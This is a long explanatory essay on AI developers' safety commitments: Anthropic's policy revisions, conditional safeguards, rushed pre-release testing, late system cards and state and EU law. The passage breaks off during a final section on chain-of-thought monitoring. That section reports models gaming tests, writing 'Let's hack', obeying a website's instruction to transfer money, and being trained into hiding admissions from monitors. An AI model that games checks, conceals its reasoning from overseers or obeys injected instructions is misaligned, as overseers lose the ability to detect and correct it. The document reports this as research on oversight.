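Anthropic also rewrote parts of the policy that became difficult to meet. The early policy committed it to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. In March 2025 Anthropic removed that commitment, explaining in a changelog that dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in groups. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 with the third level of safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* argued that the company had abandoned one of its earliest promises, which would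 have required tests for the fourth level to be ready. Anthropic had announced the change, so it had not broken the policy in force, but a critic had to compare old versions of the document to see what had been removed.

The promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew in 2026 was also already less absolute than its reputation suggested. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, the company would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

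### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic has revised it four times since, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the same structure. For each dangerous capability, a table lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and, in the next column, what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe reliably low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

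Anthropic calls the reason a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every leading developer does, so if one paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

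Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, cited as another reason "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", in a passage Gallagher quotes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. If crossing a threshold could stop the company's work, everyone who assessed a model had a reason to conclude that it was below the threshold. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

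A later event fits Karnofsky's argument. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its policy counts this threshold as met if Anthropic either observes AI doubling the pace of AI progress or expects it to. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based the declaration on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The declaration also had lighter consequences than it once would have, because it triggered plans for better security and monitoring, whereas the older policy required safeguards at a similar threshold.

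Critics accept that pausing alone is costly, but argue that people valued the promise because it would still apply when rivals were ahead. On this view, a promise that lapses under competition gives no protection against commercial pressure. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety promises, notes that the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". In an exchange described by Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the new policy among reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for.

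Gallagher also objects to how Anthropic responded to California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to comply with the law and left its detailed policy voluntary. This made the later withdrawal easier, because if Anthropic had filed the detailed policy under SB 53, it would have had to change a document with legal force.

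Anthropic's argument is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Stopping the training of a new model may achieve little if a rival trains a similar one a month later. Filters that stop customers from getting help with biological weapons make Anthropic's own product less dangerous even if a rival has none, though a determined customer could go to the rival. Anthropic still lists those filters among the things it will do regardless of competitors, and it has kept the other promises it can afford to keep alone. The promise to pause, which is the most expensive, now depends on what competitors do.

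Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and it said so more clearly in April 2026 after readers raised the point. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November the company moved the start of training for its next model to January. That month Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Under the old policy, outsiders could have compared such a decision with a rule, but now they have to rely on Amodei's judgment of when a delay is worthwhile.

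### When the board and the trust must both agree

Anthropic replaced part of the old promise with a rule about who must approve a decision. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify them. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

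The procedure changes if the company relies on "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little danger given the danger that other developers' systems unavoidably create. If that argument "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", version 3.4 requires both the board and the trust to explicitly approve the report. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the rule more broadly, as covering decisions based "partly" on such an argument. Under version 3.4, partial reliance does not require the two approvals, but if Anthropic also finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish more about its competitors, its reasons for continuing and its efforts to get governments to act.

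The rule gives the trustees a direct veto, a power they have over almost nothing else. An executive who wants to proceed because rivals are doing so must persuade the trustees, who own no shares, and must make the argument in a document that at least 200 employees can read unredacted. The trustees can also ask for an outside review of the report, and must approve the reviewers.

But the executives decide first whether the rule applies. They could argue that a model is safe enough in absolute terms and that competition played only a minor role. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for interpreting the policy. Sharma asks who ensures that the company gets the approvals before proceeding, and the policy doesn't assign that specific duty to anyone. The policy also requires approval of a report that appears only a few times a year, but executives may decide to launch a model between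 reports.

The trust cannot veto changes to the rule itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. A board majority could therefore remove the requirement for the trust's approval even if the trustees objected, provided it published the new text by the day the change took effect. The trustees' main protection is their power to replace four of the seven directors.

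Anthropic does not seem to have needed the two approvals for its August 2026 report, which rated the risk of catastrophe from its models as low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with that rating for the danger from automated research, and also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, against a threshold of two. When the measurement is that close, the decision depends heavily on who makes it and what they would have to do if they decided that the company had crossed the threshold.

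### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. The table compares their clauses with Anthropic's remaining promises to delay and with a promise in the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles.

| Document | Conduct of a competitor | Effect on the company | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | Confirm the facts, acknowledge the change publicly, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, stay more protective than the competitor |
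| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 version | Does not adopt similar protections | May not adopt its own | None attached to the clause |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Is close behind, without proven safeguards | Need not delay | Board and trust approve if the argument about rivals plays a major role |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and is safety-conscious | Must stop competing and help | OpenAI judges whether the competitor qualifies |

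Google DeepMind argued, much as Anthropic later did, that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant developer applies them. It therefore presented them as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. OpenAI gave itself less freedom, since its clause would require it to stay safer than the competitor whose conduct it was citing.

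Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has developed, or is about to develop, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards. Anthropic must then match or exceed those safeguards before it continues.

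Neither situation covers a close race in which no company knows how careful its rivals are, which is roughly how AI companies have competed since ChatGPT. Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information to tell whether either situation applies. It is then free to continue, because it has no duty to delay without good evidence about its rivals. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without them.

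The OpenAI Charter requires more restraint in response to competition. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said that a better-than-even chance of success within two years might trigger the promise. The promise is meant to prevent the most dangerous part of a race, when companies close to succeeding have the strongest reason to skip safety precautions.

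OpenAI itself would judge whether a competitor was safety-conscious and close to success, and its leaders would have a strong incentive to doubt both. The promise also became harder to keep as the company grew. A research nonprofit could offer a rival its staff and ideas, but a company with investors, customers and contracts for computing power would have to abandon much of its business. OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking this clause to stop competing with another developer. The merger with Anthropic that its directors discussed in November 2023 might have had a similar effect, but those talks arose from the crisis over Altman's dismissal.

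### Three developers and one safeguard

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, each spend three extra weeks testing every model before release. Each has promised to do this only as long as the other two do. While all three keep testing, each developer's condition is met, and the arrangement can last for years.

Then C skips the extra tests to beat A to a launch. A's and B's promises lapse, although neither company has changed its mind about the value of testing. If C regrets its decision a month later and starts testing again, A and B can each still point out that the other is not testing. The promises allow everyone to stop after one defection but don't require anyone to start again. For testing to resume, all three must start together, or one must test for a while without the others.

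Suppose each of the three developers has a 10 per cent chance in a given year of dropping the tests for reasons of its own, independently of the others. The chance that none does so is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. With conditional promises, the others follow if one drops the tests, so the industry has a 27 per cent chance of losing the safeguard completely. If the promises were unconditional, all three would drop the tests only if each did so separately, a chance of 0.1 per cent.

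That comparison overrates unconditional promises, because it assumes that A and B would go on testing while C took their customers. Anthropic's withdrawal suggests that a company may abandon an unconditional promise if it expects to lose customers by keeping it. Conditional promises can also discourage a company from being the first to stop testing. If C knows that A and B will stop as soon as it does, it can expect to gain only three weeks on one launch and then compete with two equally hasty rivals. This works if A and B would notice quickly and C cares about later launches, but not if C thinks that the next model could decide the race or that nobody would find out it had skipped the tests.

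A mistake can have the same effect as a defection. If A wrongly believes that C has stopped testing, A may stop too, and B then has a real defection to respond to. The false rumour before ChatGPT's launch shows how little evidence a worried company may need before it reacts. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts would help if the people checking them were not the ones planning the launch.

OpenAI's other conditions limit how far a company can weaken its safeguards in response to a rival. Suppose A, B and C all test for three weeks, and C cuts its testing to one. If A and B must stay more protective than C, they can cut theirs to eight days but cannot stop testing. But this sets no fixed minimum, because C still determines roughly how much testing the industry does. If C stops testing, A and B need to do only slightly more than none.

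If B must publicly announce that it is lowering a safeguard because of C, customers, journalists and officials learn what C did, and C may have to restore its tests. A notice published several weeks before the change would give these outsiders time to act, while an acknowledgment on the day mainly creates a record. The notice could also spread the problem, because A can use it as the evidence it needs to invoke its own clause.

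Requiring approval is a check within a single company. If A's executives need the consent of a board and a trust to stop testing, C's defection allows A to stop but doesn't make stopping automatic. The trustees might refuse, and B would then find it harder to claim that its own safeguards no longer make a difference, because A would still be testing. But the trustees will hear the same argument as the executives, that holding back alone achieves little, and they will depend on the executives for much of their information about rivals. The approval requirement is most useful if someone presents the trustees with the opposing case.

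None of these conditions would get the three companies testing again once all had stopped. One of them would have to resume first, accepting a disadvantage without knowing whether the others would follow. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes a similar first move between countries. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, while governments try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to them. His promise would also depend on a competitor, but the pause would come first, giving the competitor time to respond.

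## Testing before release and publishing the results

Nearly all the leading AI companies say they test models before release, and most also publish a system card with each model. AI companies seldom promise to test for any fixed length of time. Rushed tests leave little to put in a system card, and without a card outsiders can't tell whether the tests were rushed.

### Where the two practices began

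In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages over nine months while it studied how people might misuse it. It set a more demanding precedent with GPT-4. OpenAI said in April 2023 that it had spent more than six months making the finished model safer before release, and more than 50 outside experts had tried to draw out dangerous behaviour.

The practice of publishing test results grew out of work at Google. In 2018 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers issue a short "model card" with each model, stating its intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people. OpenAI later adopted the name "system card" for longer documents that also cover the filters and rules around a model. It published GPT-4's system card on the day the model launched in March 2023.

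Governments then asked companies to promise what some of them were already doing. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack them to find dangerous behaviour, and to publish reports on major new models. Those reports should cover the safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the red-teaming results, according to the passage quoted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

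At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a partly different group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group included xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments. The companies promised to assess serious risks before deploying a model, to publish a safety framework, and not to deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. They also promised public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

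The companies had promised to run tests and publish reports. Neither text set a minimum time for the tests or a deadline for the reports, so the companies could still decide how long to test and when to publish.

### Testing time at OpenAI

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders chose a May launch date for GPT-4o, the first big model to fall under the company's Preparedness Framework. That left one week for the framework's catastrophic-risk tests. According to a *Washington Post* investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal, some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry, and OpenAI sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests began. One person said, "We basically failed at the process."

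OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners". A member of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to finish them, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks beforehand and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars arranging for human evaluators in several cities. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that there would be little time to review them. In April, the team and executives had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

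The fallback is the best part of this defence because it meant a bad result could change what customers received. But it also protected the launch date. A clear failure would have triggered the fallback, but there was no obvious way to get another two weeks to work on an ambiguous result. OpenAI committed to allowing more time in future, which suggests it accepted that it owed its testers more than a week.

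Eleven months later the *Financial Times* reported that testing time at OpenAI had fallen further. The story drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. Staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model then being tested as o3, which works through problems step by step before answering, and attributes the rush to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," a current tester said, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

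The report also criticized two of OpenAI's testing practices. OpenAI had said it would test for misuse by fine-tuning, which means giving a copy of the model extra training on, say, specialist biology, to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. It had apparently done this only with older, less capable models. It had also run some tests on checkpoints, versions saved before training was complete, rather than on the slightly different models that customers received. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models, that no standard requires fine-tuning tests, and that automation had made its testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

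Comparing six months with a few days exaggerates the decline, because the six months for GPT-4 included work to change the model's behaviour, while the later figure covers only the time evaluators had with a model. A company should also get faster at testing after several similar models. But Windows Central notes that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. Automated tests run over a few days would probably miss dangers like these and find only the ones their designers had in mind.

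Developers have published little about how long outside evaluators had with the models of 2026, so the comparison is hard to extend to them. There has been some progress on checkpoints. xAI's card for Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, states that its results come from the final deployed version unless it says otherwise. That month The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI was delaying a model called Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders, so safety concerns can still delay a launch. It also reported that Anthropic had stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems after disclosing breaches of its own. More testing is not always safer if the tests can do damage. OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them, which may eventually matter more than how many days evaluators get before a launch.

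### Three launches without a card

Companies had published model and system cards late before, but in 2025 the lapses came close together. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, on 2 February and published its system card weeks later. In April Meta released Llama 4 with a card that researchers criticised as short and lacking in detail. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 4 drew the most criticism, and each company responded differently.

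Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March without a model card, announcing that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". A six-page card appeared on 16 April. Google maintained that the model was still experimental, and Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, explains that the company publishes technical reports only for models past that stage. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed report once per model family, with the one for the 2.5 series to follow after the series became generally available.

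*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports two possible explanations from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington research group. Google might have released its best model before finishing the safety tests, or it might have adopted a policy of holding back results until every user had access. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". If its statement about testing before release was true, the second explanation is more likely, and Google had results in March that it chose not to publish.

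The longer report came out in late June, about three months after the public could first use the model. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. It also said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had been among the testers of Gemini 2.5, a question it had left unanswered in April.

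According to a list of OpenAI's safety lapses in spring 2025 in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company released GPT-4.1 on 14 April. OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks, and the strongest of them, o3, came out two days later with a system card. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and tests of GPT-4o had found some risks below the company's threshold for withholding a model. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the improvement had brought GPT-4.1 closer to that threshold.

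Outsiders tried to fill the gap. SplxAI, which sells red-teaming, set up GPT-4.1 as a financial adviser with the safety instructions it had used for GPT-4o and ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations. It found that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to stray from its task and allow deliberate misuse. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that SplxAI got better results after spending four or five hours writing new instructions on OpenAI's advice. The finding therefore mostly shows what happens when customers switch models without rewriting their instructions, as many businesses would, and provides little evidence about catastrophic risks. In May OpenAI published some safety scores for GPT-4.1 on a new web page of evaluation results, but not a full system card.

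xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no card and no explanation, days after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on the social network X. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, writes that the company did not respond when asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and a break with the practices of other major developers. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom Futurism quotes, complained that there was no system card and no information about dangerous capabilities. He said he had hesitated to criticise a competitor.

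xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published six weeks later, shows why they wanted one. It describes biology capabilities well above the level of human experts. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 answered between 60 and 71 per cent of the questions correctly, depending on the product, against 22 per cent for experts. On finding errors in laboratory procedures, it scored 44 to 47 per cent against 38. xAI said it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons and judged the overall risk low. But the card, dated 20 August, describes the versions of Grok 4 then on sale and does not give the date on which xAI added the filters, so it does not show whether customers had unfiltered access to those capabilities in July.

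xAI has behaved more like its rivals since. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published that September, reports tests that the company ran before release. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4, also published a warning of its own: in its *Grok 4* listing, it says its tests found the model less aligned, meaning less reliably safe in its behaviour, than others it offered directly.

The companies' excuses are more informative than their delays under the standard of acceptance that Perry and Tucker take from Hart. Google and OpenAI argued that the rule did not yet apply, or did not apply to the model in question, but neither claimed that a developer may launch its best model and tell the public nothing. xAI offered no argument in July but produced the missing document in August. Some of its critics worked for competing companies, and they treated publication as something xAI owed the public,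 whether or not their own employers had published on time.

### What counts as a release, and what counts as the frontier

The norm is to publish a card when a company releases a frontier model. Google defended itself by arguing that its model did not yet count as released, while OpenAI argued that its model was not a frontier model.

Google explained in a footnote to a later edition of its model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, that the model previously called "Preview" would now be "Experimental (03-25)", after its March date, and that a newer version from May would take over the name "Preview". People had been using the March model for weeks by then, and the new label did not change their exposure to it. Google DeepMind likewise notes in its index, *Model cards*, that an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, "was released as an experimental model only".

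A company has decent reasons to publish less about a trial version, since the model may change within weeks and a small group of testers faces less danger than the whole public. But neither reason applies well to a model that Google offered to the public and widely to American college students. Publishing less about previews could also excuse a company from ever reporting fully. If a developer released a new preview every three months, each replacing the last before it was declared generally available, millions of people could use the developer's best models all year without it having to publish a full report on any of them.

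*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the White House commitments, which define the frontier differently. The July 2023 version covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best model. The July wording exempts any company that is behind its rivals, while the September wording exempts any new model weaker than the company's own best, however many people will use it.

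When CyberScoop asked about GPT-4.1, OpenAI cited the July wording. Its reading of the text was hard to fault, and GPT-4.1 would probably have been exempt under the September wording too. But OpenAI had published safety reports for earlier models of the same kind, which was more than it had promised. Under pressure, it used the written commitment to justify doing less than it had been doing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether such models need testing, but objected that OpenAI had not been clear about backing away from its earlier commitment.

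Gallagher reports two later cases that raised similar questions of scope. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. It scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Google first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and then said that it had done additional tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, the public had used the new model for seven days while Google answered questions by pointing to evaluations of the old one.

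In the other case, xAI adopted a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model for writing software. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may matter more in a model that acts on a user's computer than in one that only chats. xAI had at least chosen a number. If it had promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptably low", nobody could have shown that the model exceeded the limit.

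### Two attempts to score the promises

To measure whether companies kept the eight White House commitments, Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They applied the questions to all 16 companies that had signed. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Press reports and leaks did not count.

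OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files needed to run a stolen copy of a model. The average score for this was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

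A zero can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did something and did not disclose it. The second is a serious possibility for the security of model weights, because a company has good reason not to reveal its defences to thieves and never promised to describe them. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, was a promise to publish, so a company whose documents show nothing under that heading has broken it.

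High scores also need careful interpretation. OpenAI ranked first for a period that includes 2024, when it gave its testers one week for GPT-4o. If the question is only whether a company red-teams its models, the answer is yes whether the work took a week or six months. The period studied also ends just before the missing cards of 2025. The study mainly recommends that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been kept, and require companies to publish it.

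*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the companies' own policies. It scores 12 safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

These low marks partly reflect the standard, because aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from. It is fairer to compare each company with the best that other AI companies already do. A framework that took the strongest commitment on each criterion from among the 12 would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The combined framework would score 75 per cent there, against a median of 20. Companies would struggle to claim that these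 commitments are impossible, since another developer has already made each of them.

The detailed governance scores are directly relevant to who can delay a launch. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and only Anthropic (75 per cent) and G42, Cohere and Microsoft (25 per cent each) scored higher. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, in which staff who don't run a process check whether others follow it. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say.

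This study measures companies' written commitments, and a company may do more than it has committed to in writing or ignore those commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved judgment. The frameworks have since changed. Anthropic's score predates February 2026, when the company withdrew its promise to pause. Neither study can show whether anyone at a company could say no to a launch, because that would require seeing the discussions in which somebody tried.

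### California, New York and the European Union

The companies that signed the White House commitments said they would keep them until regulation covered the same issues. Three sets of rules now partly cover those issues. They turn practice into law, as Congress did with the two-term tradition, but let the companies decide much more of what the law requires.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
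|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Testing | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much as in California | Evaluate models that pose systemic risks |
| Publishing results | Report no later than deployment | Much as in California | Report to the EU's AI Office by launch, with a public summary only where managing the risk requires one |
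| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforced by | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

SB 53 defines both of the words that companies had stretched. It defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company cannot avoid the definition by pointing to a stronger rival. It counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to others for use, whatever the model is labeled. Access mainly meant for developing or evaluating the model is exempt. A company might claim this exemption for a public preview, but it would have to convince the attorney general or a court that it had opened the model to the public mainly as a test. The computing threshold also has a weakness,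 because it excludes dangerous models that took less computing to train.

SB 53 does much less to regulate testing time. The largest developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risks, summarise the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. They need not say how many days anyone had to test, and a week is enough if the company's own framework allows it. The law also defines catastrophic risks narrowly. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the model must foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways.

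Signing the European code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its binding duties under the AI Act. A company that refuses must show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. The code comes closer than either American law to the norm about testing time because it asks companies to give evaluators adequate resources, though "adequate" is open to the same dispute that OpenAI had over GPT-4o. Companies send their reports under the code to officials first, so outside researchers may learn less from them than from an ordinary system card.

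The maximum penalties in California and Europe differ greatly. Gallagher says California's would do little to deter a company like OpenAI, which investors then valued at $730 billion. Europe's rises with a company's revenue. At 3 per cent, it would be almost $600 million for Anthropic, whose revenue was nearly $20 billion a year at about that time.

Codification has probably made some companies more careful about their paperwork. xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and declared that the framework complied with the law. But a law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write frameworks that demand little. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, defends this flexibility, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the right tests. Gallagher prefers the financial accounting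 model, in which an independent expert body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees that body.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, the group Gallagher writes for, argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model, and that OpenAI had launched without them. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance".

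OpenAI again disputed the scope of its commitment. It told Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work on its own for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. Adler and Mowshowitz both read the original wording and found no ambiguity. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure a model's ability to work on its own for long periods, on which its reading depended. Even if OpenAI did mean this, the Midas Project reasonably replies that a company unsure of its own rule should clarify it before a launch.

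A court could settle such a dispute, though none has so far. When Google's model card was late, no one had that power. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but no fine under SB 53 is publicly known. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires only that a company adopt a plan of its own choosing, follow it and be honest about it. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.

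## Leaving a model's written reasoning out of training rewards

Pre-release tests show how a model behaves when it is being tested, and models increasingly recognise tests. Developers therefore also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This reasoning is good evidence only if training has not taught the model to make it look good. Some developers now treat it as a rule that whatever scores a model during training should not have access to its reasoning.

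Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why models produce it. The transformer, the design behind most current models, has a fixed number of processing layers, probably around 100 in the most advanced. Transformers used to fail on questions that needed more steps than that. Since about 2024, models have worked around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, reading it back in, and repeating until they reach an answer. Developers adopted the method because it made models more capable, and people's ability to read the text was a lucky side effect.

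*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use a model's written reasoning. An automated monitor, typically a second language model, reads the reasoning and flags suspicious passages so that the developer can block or investigate an action. Models that exploit a flaw in their task often write that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". In another example, a model wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. A monitor with access only to the transfer might have classified it as an ordinary payment.

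### How a grader can spoil the evidence

Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader may be a simple program or another language model. If the grader receives only the final result, the score does not directly reward reasoning for sounding honest.

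Suppose a model is asked to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests, and the model writes in its reasoning that it will change the tests instead. A grader that deducts points for this penalises both the cheating and the admission, so the model can score better by dropping either one. If it drops only the admission, it still cheats, but a monitor reading its reasoning no longer has anything to flag.

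Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found this effect in research published in early 2025, and advised developers not to apply strong training pressure directly to the chain of thought. The effect does not always appear. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier work found inconsistent evidence on whether such training makes models harder to monitor.

Developers who follow the norm can still read the reasoning and act on it, for example by fixing a task that rewarded cheating, as long as they keep the reasoning out of the reward. Even these fixes carry some risk, because a developer who repeatedly changes the training in response to what monitors find may end up with models whose reasoning reveals less.

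### From advice to a partial consensus

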